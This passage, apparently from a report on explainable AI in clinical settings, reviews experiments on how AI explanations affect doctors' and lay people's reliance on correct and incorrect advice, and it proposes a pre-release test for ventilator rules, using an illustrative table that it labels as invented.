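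In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A learned model classified ten photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, others saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and others read an explanation by a large language model. The table shows how much the model's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

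| What lay people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation produced the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the model was right five times out of six. It also did the most harm when the model was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the advice was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, adding the explanation would lower average accuracy if the model were right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

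The written explanations rarely mentioned signs that weren't in the photograph, but they presented ambiguous features as support for whatever the model had predicted. In one case, the model labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma. The explanation said that the mole's two halves did not match, and a lay reader could look at the photograph and agree.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition, with no list to choose from. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The model's advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.27). When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever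 explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient and credit their expertise, but the physicians' accuracy without help was already too low to fall much. If only 11 in 100 would have been right without help, accuracy can fall by at most 11 points, even if all 100 copy the model's wrong diagnosis, because the other 89 would have been wrong anyway. The lay people started at about 70 per cent, so their overreliance was much easier to see.

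A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, partly avoids this problem. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the model was right. Deferential participants were more common among the students, a small but significant difference. But this measure still mixes reliance with skill, because to avoid the label a participant had to correctly diagnose a photograph that the model got wrong.

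Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely, which can help a doctor judge when to ask a dermatologist. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without the model.

The main figures appear unchanged in the published version. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a report on the Nature Medicine version, matches the earlier version on lay people's results with the prediction alone and with written explanations, and on physicians' gains. It also notes that the difference between the physicians' two gains is not significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, omits this and says clinicians "performed best" with no explanation.

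### Does it matter who decides first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the model's advice. Some made their own diagnosis before seeing it. Others made a first diagnosis with the advice, then reconsidered after the researchers hid it.

The share of lay people who deferred to the advice was 8.4 points higher when the advice came first, though this difference could have been due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia's biomedical informatics department describes this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance.

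Final accuracy, however, did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57). The preprint's abstract says that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong, but the results in the body are mainly about deference. The order may therefore affect how people reach a diagnosis without much changing how often they are right. The German ventilator screen shows its recommendation immediately, so a nurse who hasn't yet chosen a setting would see the advice first.

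### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, though it again did not test if-then rules. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description, and asked for a diagnosis. A control group had no help. The other three groups got advice from GPT-4, each in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

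| Format | Advice was right | Accuracy gain over no advice | Followed advice when diagnosis and reasons were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues think detailed reasoning helped the radiologists judge when the advice was wrong.

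The last column gives little support for that. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice about as often as those who read a short answer. Those who saw the list of five followed its first item especially often when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

The short answer averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the experiment compares more explanation with less. No group saw only the name of a disease.

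The accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave a short answer. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90 per cent of the time in both groups. If they diagnosed 20 per cent of cases correctly when the advice was wrong, one more case with correct advice would raise the group's accuracy by (90 − 20)/20, or 3.5 points, which is about half of the 7.2-point difference.

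Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice being right. After they adjusted for whether the advice was right, the step-by-step group still did better (p = 0.016). But when they used only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the format made no significant difference. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6 per cent with short answers and 95.8 per cent with the list. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The format may well have helped, but some of the gain probably came from the advice being right more often.

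They also cite studies of older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming their own ideas, but hardly helped afterwards. Making doctors decide first may therefore protect them from bad advice but also make them less open to good advice.

### One explanation, different effects on different clinicians

The results so far are averages over groups of clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues looked at individuals in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Ten British clinicians, nine of them sonographers, used an ultrasound image of the baby's head to estimate how far a pregnancy had progressed. Sonographers normally measure the head and use a growth chart, so judging by eye was new to them.

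The clinicians worked through 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had matched to parts of the new one. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

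The average change at the last stage was small, but some individual changes were large. Error fell for six clinicians, two of them by 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images. Another, whose agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That clinician's error rose by 4.4 days.

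Some of this variation would have occurred anyway, since nobody repeats 65 estimates with exactly the same error. No group did the third stage without explanations, so the study can't show how much. Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that predicted who would benefit. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI were all unrelated to the change.

Their method would suit a ventilator system, because a recommended number is seldom simply right or wrong. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own, or didn't move towards it when it was further away. For example, if the true age is 210 days, she first says 190 and the model says 205, then moving to 200 is appropriate. If her first estimate had been 208, moving to 206 would be overreliance. By this measure, 65.8 per cent of decisions were appropriate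 with the estimate alone and 69.2 per cent with explanations, not a significant difference. Applying the method to ventilation would be harder, because nobody knows the best breathing rate for a patient.

The sonographers who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly the ones who improved. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with a study of prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their decisions. In the antidepressant study, too, ratings of usefulness did not follow accuracy, and the radiologists rated all three formats as similarly helpful. Because there were only ten sonographers, their result is weak evidence against these findings.

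### Good reasons for bad advice

An explanation can be medically correct even when the model's advice is wrong, and vice versa. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how these combinations affect people who read chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with advice alone and 20 each with advice plus a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 70 per cent of the time, and three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained.

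Kayser and colleagues have a name for each combination.

| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

In one case, the model wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave explanations that the radiologists had rated highly, and participants tended to agree with it. Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format.

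A medically sensible explanation therefore helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong. The ventilator rule sounds medically sensible, so it would mislead a clinician treating the patient with severe asthma. A rule with an odd threshold, such as the split at 92.1 mmHg in the decision tree for ventilator settings, would help clinicians spot a bad recommendation but confuse them about a good one.

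The radiologists' ratings did not cover fidelity, which also matters here. If the advice is wrong because the model relies on something medically irrelevant, a faithful rule would show this, but a rule that leaves out the irrelevant input would be misleading. Some of the rule sets that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students left out race and gender in this way.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to rules

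Expertise explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Lay people lost the most accuracy when the model was wrong, probably because they had no medical knowledge to check a plausible paragraph against. But training did not fully protect any group of doctors. Psychiatrists chose worse drugs after wrong advice, doctors who could read X-rays relied too much on written explanations, and specialist radiologists usually accepted a wrong diagnosis if it came at the top of a list. The primary care physicians look like an exception mainly because their task was so hard.

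This gives some support to the German physicians' concern about users with little expertise, if they meant clinical expertise. A patient's relative reading a ventilator rule has as little medical knowledge to check it against as a lay person looking at a mole. No group in these experiments closely matches the four German nurses, who knew ventilation well but not AI.

The task matters because it determines what readers can check. A physician can look at a photograph and see that a border is regular, even if the explanation is wrong about it. Checking a ventilator rule is less useful, because an Anchors rule contains only conditions that the patient meets. A nurse who compares "carbon dioxide above 55" with a reading of 62 will find that they match, even when the recommendation is wrong. She may feel that she has verified the advice when she has only verified the blood gas result. To catch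 the error, she has to think of a condition that the rule leaves out, which is much harder than noticing a false one.

It is risky to assume that any of these effects would be the same size for explanations in a different format. The written explanations for skin disease were fluent paragraphs, and Xu and colleagues think people believed them because they read like a complete story. A one-line rule is much less like a story and may persuade people less, but its exact numbers could make it look more scientific. The insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which used rules, gave only weak evidence that the rules made lay people follow advice more often.

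Two findings do carry over. Wrong advice can harm decisions with or without an explanation, and neither average accuracy nor clinicians' ratings show whether the explanation adds to the harm. To settle this for rules extracted from a model, a study would need to compare the same recommendation with and without the rule and score the results separately for right and wrong advice, which none of these studies did. The German physicians predicted that the rule would give false security. Their prediction fits the effect of written explanations on lay people, but the antidepressant experiment neither confirms nor refutes it for clinicians.

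## Can warnings, layers or other explanations remove the danger?

Instead of showing a bare rule or leaving it out, designers could add a warning, print figures beside the rule, show it only to some users, replace it with another kind of explanation, or have a language model reword it. A rule can make a wrong recommendation look well founded, and a nurse may remember the rule and wrongly apply it to another patient. A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing about the other.

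### A notice that the rule is approximate

The notice on the ventilator screen could be one line under the rule: "This is a simplified description of the system and does not hold for all patients." It should stop a nurse from thinking that the model is as simple as the rule.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a similar disclosure with heat maps instead of rules. They asked 418 adults in the United Kingdom to each judge 15 predictions about whether a mark on the skin was melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how familiar the image was to the model.

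Participants first got one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Three contained two examples, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth had one of each plus a limitation notice showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the skin was the same.

Participants who saw a pair of examples and the notice about the model's weakness gave its predictions an average trust rating of 73 out of 100. Those who saw the same examples without the notice averaged 71, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Participants who saw neither the examples nor the notice averaged 67, but the gap between them and the first group could reflect the examples as well as the notice.

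More trust in a model may be warranted, so Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the model's accuracy on the cases that person had seen. The notice group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six. The cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in these distances, and the introduction explained only about another 3 per cent. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the experiment can't show whether a notice stops people from following wrong advice.

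The evidence on rules is no more encouraging. Lakkaraju and Bastani told their law students in advance that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the misleading rules still trusted the model.

A more specific notice might work better. If the notice reads "Does not hold for all patients," the nurse has to guess which patients are exceptions. For the invented three-leaf tree, designers could write, "For patients with chronic lung disease, this rule usually differs from the system." But an engineer would first have to measure fidelity separately for patients with lung disease, and she could then often put the exception into the rule instead.

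The German physicians objected that caveats use up resources. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and seven of them asked for explanations that were simple, concise or optional. One junior doctor said that people use the tools that take the least effort. Staff who see the same caveat fifty times will probably stop reading it. An introduction takes a few minutes once, but a nurse would have to remember it for months, whereas the British participants started their task straight after reading theirs.

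The notice also does little to prevent the other harm. A nurse can accept that a rule only approximates a program and still think the rule is a sensible way to treat patients. Designers would need to add a second sentence, such as "Nobody has tested this rule as a treatment guideline." Even then, she might remember "55" and "7.30" long after forgetting the warnings.

### Figures beside the rule

Ming and colleagues wanted users to see how certain the model is about each rule, so besides fidelity they used the rule's support and its confidence, which they measured against the model's output. Users could also hide rules whose support or confidence fell below a chosen level.

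Suppose that 80 of 1,000 past patients had carbon dioxide above 55 mmHg and a pH below 7.30, and that the model recommended 22 breaths a minute for 76 of them. The screen could print "95%, 80 patients" beside the rule. To read this correctly, a nurse would have to know the following:

- The 95 per cent counts agreement with the model. It says nothing about how many of the 80 patients did well.
- It describes other patients. An Anchors rule always matches the recommendation for the patient it explains, so 95 per cent is not the chance that this recommendation is right.
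- It is an average. If the four exceptions are among five patients with severe asthma, the rule matches the model for only one in five of them.
- Some methods count simulated patients, so "80 patients" might not mean 80 people.

She would also have to distinguish this percentage from the one on the first screen, which shows how certain the system is of its recommendation. Calling the new figure "confidence" would make the two easier to confuse.

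Even developers can give such figures more meaning than they have. *From Rules to Reports*, by Festa, Della Porta and colleagues, describes a web tool that predicts diabetes and explains each prediction with a reworded Anchors rule. The tool displays a "reliability score" derived from the rule's coverage, to help users spot unreliable predictions. But coverage measures only the share of simulated patients who meet the rule's conditions, which averaged about one in ten for the model they chose. A rule of any breadth can explain a correct or an incorrect prediction. Festa and colleagues suggest that convoluted rules often go with low model confidence. That is plausible for patients near the model's dividing line, but they do not compare error rates for narrow and broad rules.

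Hiding rules with little support makes the display tidier, but it can also remove the exception a nurse most needs to know about. For example, if a rule for patients with severe asthma covers five people in 1,000, a cut-off of 1 per cent removes it.

Counts of the exceptions would probably help her more than a percentage. She could understand "The system chose a different setting for 4 of 80 similar patients, and all 4 had severe asthma" without any technical vocabulary, and she would know what to check. She still would not know whether either setting was right.

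### Rules behind a button or a log-in

Jung and colleagues had already put the rule on a second screen, and the physicians still wanted it removed. A second screen protects only the people who never open it, because the rule is just as misleading to those who do.

Only two of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed suggested that junior staff need explanations more, because they are still learning, and that senior staff would look mainly when the system's output surprised them. The researchers recorded opinions and did not watch anyone use the tool. But if the two clinicians are right, less expert staff will open the second screen more often.

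Suppose the rule is on a second screen. A junior nurse opens it for 20 per cent of recommendations and misreads it 30 per cent of the times they open it, while a senior nurse opens it for 5 per cent and misreads it 10 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 recommendations each, the junior nurse misreads the rule 60 times and the senior nurse 5 times. If the rule were on the first screen and both nurses read it every time, they would misread it 300 and 100 times. Putting the rule on the second screen therefore prevents 95 per cent of the senior nurse's misreadings but only 80 per cent of the junior nurse's.

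People who open an explanation only when they are in doubt will see fewer rules, but they may see them when a rule can do the most damage. For example, a nurse treating a patient with severe asthma thinks 22 breaths a minute is too fast, so she opens the second screen to find out why the system recommends it. She reads that carbon dioxide is above 55 and pH is below 7.30, sees that both are true, and drops her correct objection.

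Showing the rule only to users who log in as physicians would be a poor way to select for expertise, because it would include a first-year resident and exclude a nurse with nine years of experience in ventilation. The hospital could also require users to pass a test first, such as predicting the system's recommendations for ten patients, including some exceptions to the rule. Passing would show that they understood the model, but not that they knew how to ventilate a patient with asthma.

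Restricting access to the rules also fails if the people who see them repeat them to colleagues. The junior doctor who valued low effort warned that the output of such tools can become "bargaining chips" between members of a clinical team, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A resident who has seen the rule can quote it to a nurse who hasn't, and the nurse may give way without having had a chance to examine it.

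Rahman and colleagues recommend letting clinicians adjust how much detail they see. This suits people who know what they don't understand, but many participants in Chromik and colleagues' experiment discovered gaps in their understanding only when they saw their test scores.

### Something other than a rule

The German first screen already had a certainty percentage and a warning about unusual inputs. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians also wanted to know how certain a prediction was or how it might be biased. Neither a percentage nor a warning pairs a condition with an action, so a nurse can't memorise it and apply it to another patient. Both also help her decide whether to check this recommendation more carefully.

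A certainty figure is useful only if it is accurate. Of every 100 recommendations marked "80 per cent certain", about 80 should turn out to be right. A laboratory can examine tissue to determine whether a recommendation about melanoma was right, but nobody knows the best breathing rate, so designers would have to decide what the percentage measures there and tell users.

A warning about unfamiliar patients could help where a rule fails. The reliability score in the melanoma experiment compared how the network processed a new image with how it had processed similar training images. A prediction could be extreme but unreliable, such as a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 with a reliability score of 11. A similar warning for the ventilator system might read, "The system has learned from few patients like this one," which would give the nurse in the asthma case a reason to doubt the recommendation.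 But if the model's inputs contain no trace of the asthma, no score computed from them can detect it. All the British participants saw the reliability score, so their results can't show whether it helped.

Attributions and counterfactuals are weaker substitutes. An attribution bar chart has no thresholds to memorise, but the readers in Xuan and colleagues' experiment inferred too much from one. A counterfactual such as "At a carbon dioxide of 50, the system would have recommended 16 breaths" gives the nurse two settings and a number to remember, so she could learn an untested treatment rule from it almost as easily as from an if-then sentence.

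Different methods can also give different attributions for the same output. Rahman and colleagues showed their 14 clinicians two such cases from a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a hospital patient may deteriorate. Each explanation listed the three factors that contributed most. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm first, but the other method's list didn't include it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

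The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much. They said they would examine the patient anyway, and a senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But the researchers had chosen both cases because the prediction was correct. Ignoring a poor explanation does no harm when the alarm is correct, but it could if the alarm were wrong and the strange explanation were the only clue to the error.

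An alarm is also more acceptable than a recommended setting, because it sends someone to the bedside, where they can look for themselves. The same senior doctor said he would trust the tool to list the patients he should see first, but not to choose a drug or its dose. Recommending a breathing rate is much closer to choosing a dose than to listing patients.

Some of the information the clinicians wanted was about the patient rather than the model. Ten asked for clinical data such as trends in vital signs, and nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses. A graph of the patient's carbon dioxide over the past six hours cannot misdescribe the model, because it makes no claim about how the model works. Replacing the rule with this graph and a note that the patient has asthma would give the nurse what she needs to question the recommendation.

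### Who writes the explanation?

Designers could also replace the rule with a few sentences written for clinicians, but developers seem to find these hard to write. Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, studied 124 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some work experience. The students had about eight hours to design explanations for an imaginary phone app that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for eye damage from diabetes.

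Every student received a written policy that asked for clear and accessible explanations. Some also received half a page of extra requirements, such as using language at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. The researchers judged that only 2 per cent of the students produced explanations that were clear and accessible to the intended readers, and the longer policy made no difference. Although 81 per cent were writing for medical professionals and 48 per cent for patients, 79 per cent included a technical statistic called Cohen's kappa. Most used Anchors to highlight parts of the photograph, and many did not explain how to read the result.

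The students had no training in eye disease or in talking to patients, and a class on Anchors just before the task probably encouraged them to use it. The researchers, not nurses, judged the explanations. The students rarely noticed the problem, which matters more for a hospital than these limitations. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear, but Abba Omar and colleagues agreed with only two of them. Few realized that they would need to test the explanations on users.

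### Rules reworded by a language model

Festa and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 in their diabetes tool because a language model can write clear sentences in seconds. One of their Anchors rules had the conditions "glucose above 147.034 and body mass index above 32.772". At first ChatGPT repeated such rules literally or misused terms like "coverage", so the researchers revised their instructions four times. The final instructions discouraged numbers, rules and words like "model", and the tool now refers to "high blood sugar and weight".

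That phrase is easier to read, but it is a different rule. A woman who is 1.85 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms has a body mass index of 29, so she doesn't meet the original condition, though most people would call 100 kilograms a high weight. A woman who is 1.50 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms has an index of 33 and does meet it. Someone who reads only the new wording would probably misclassify both women.

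Leaving out the thresholds has an advantage, since a reader can't memorise 147.034 if she never sees it. But leaving out the word "model" makes the other harm more likely. "The model predicts diabetes when these values are high" describes a program, whereas "Your high blood sugar and weight point to diabetes" is a claim about a patient. The second sentence gives the reader a medical conclusion that she would otherwise have to infer from the first. Festa and colleagues judged the texts themselves and left tests with users to future work.

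Fluent wording can't make a rule more faithful to the network, because the language model is given the rule and the prediction but not the network's computation. If the ventilator rule omits the state of the airways, the new text can only leave it out too or fill it in without evidence. The text might also explain that high carbon dioxide calls for faster breathing because the lungs are not clearing enough gas. This is correct physiology, but there is no evidence that the network used it to make the prediction.

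Rewording a rule also adds a second source of error. Suppose a rule matches the model for 95 of 100 patients, and the text misstates the rule's result for 10 of those 95. The text then matches the model for 85 patients, plus any of the other five for whom a mistake in the text happens to cancel the rule's mistake.

People may still feel that they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested seven explanations of learned models on 128 people, including attribution charts and heat maps but no if-then rules. Each person saw every explanation both alone and beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used such explanations gained the most.

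The study did not test what participants had understood, and Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it. Two details make an illusion more likely. First, participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be chance. The published sample runs to well over 100 words, so many people must have skimmed it or spent less time on the chart. Second, that sample, written for a heat map of a faulty circuit board, also includes a statement that such maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Reading this can raise trust in someone who hasn't understood the map, and self-rated understanding rose the most in this case.

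### A test before release

Since self-ratings can't establish whether a display is safe, Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, tasks in which users look for errors, and measures of whether people follow the advice. A hospital could combine all three in one experiment before it shows a rule on the ventilator screen.

The study would recruit residents and nurses who had no part in building the system and randomly assign them to see the recommendation alone, the recommendation with the rule, or the recommendation with the rule and a notice. Clinicians can't switch groups halfway, because those who had seen the rule would still remember it. The rules must come from the real model, since a mock-up can't show where an extracted rule goes wrong.

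Each clinician chooses settings for 30 past patients. Specialists have already agreed on a range of safe settings for each patient. The system's recommendation lies inside the range for 20 patients and outside it for 10. Some of the 10 have a condition that the rule leaves out, such as severe asthma. For others, someone has entered a wrong blood gas value. The rule includes that value, so these cases give it a fair chance to help.

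The study must be fairly large. The earlier figure of about 400 wrong-advice decisions per group assumes independent decisions, but ten decisions by the same nurse are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the hospital needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, times as many decisions. That is 760 decisions per group, which requires 76 clinicians in each group and 228 in all. According to *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, studies in this field typically have fewer than 25 clinicians, so several hospitals would have to work together.

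The clinicians then see new patients without the system's recommendation. For each patient, they write down what they think the system would recommend, even if they would choose something else, and how sure they are. Some patients meet the rule's conditions, some narrowly miss one, and some have asthma or lung disease. The group that never saw a rule shows how well clinicians can predict the system's recommendations from clinical knowledge alone.

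To test whether clinicians still believe a rule's threshold a month later, engineers could try to extract two rules that match the model about equally well, one with a carbon dioxide threshold of 55 mmHg and the other with 60. Half of the clinicians in each rule group see one rule, and half see the other. A month later, without the system, they say at what carbon dioxide level they would switch an imaginary patient in another hospital to 22 breaths a minute. If those who saw 60 give higher answers than those who saw 55, they have learned the number from the screen. Afterwards, the researchers must tell everyone that neither number is a treatment guideline.

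The results in the table are invented. In the last row, the figure for the group without explanations is the share who would match one of the two thresholds by chance.

| Measure | No explanation | Rule | Rule with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe setting when the advice was right | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Safe setting when the advice was wrong | 50% | 38% | 49% |
| Correct predictions of the system | 60% | 66% | 66% |
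| Average certainty about those predictions | 62% | 80% | 69% |
| Gave the screen's threshold a month later | 10% | 35% | 33% |

With these results, the notice would have prevented nearly all the extra errors clinicians made when the advice was wrong, and most of the false confidence. A hospital that stopped testing after the first day would release the rule with the notice. But a month later, whether or not they had seen the notice, a third of the clinicians would be using a threshold that nobody had tested on patients. The hospital could take the numbers out of the rule and repeat the test, or leave the rule off the screen.
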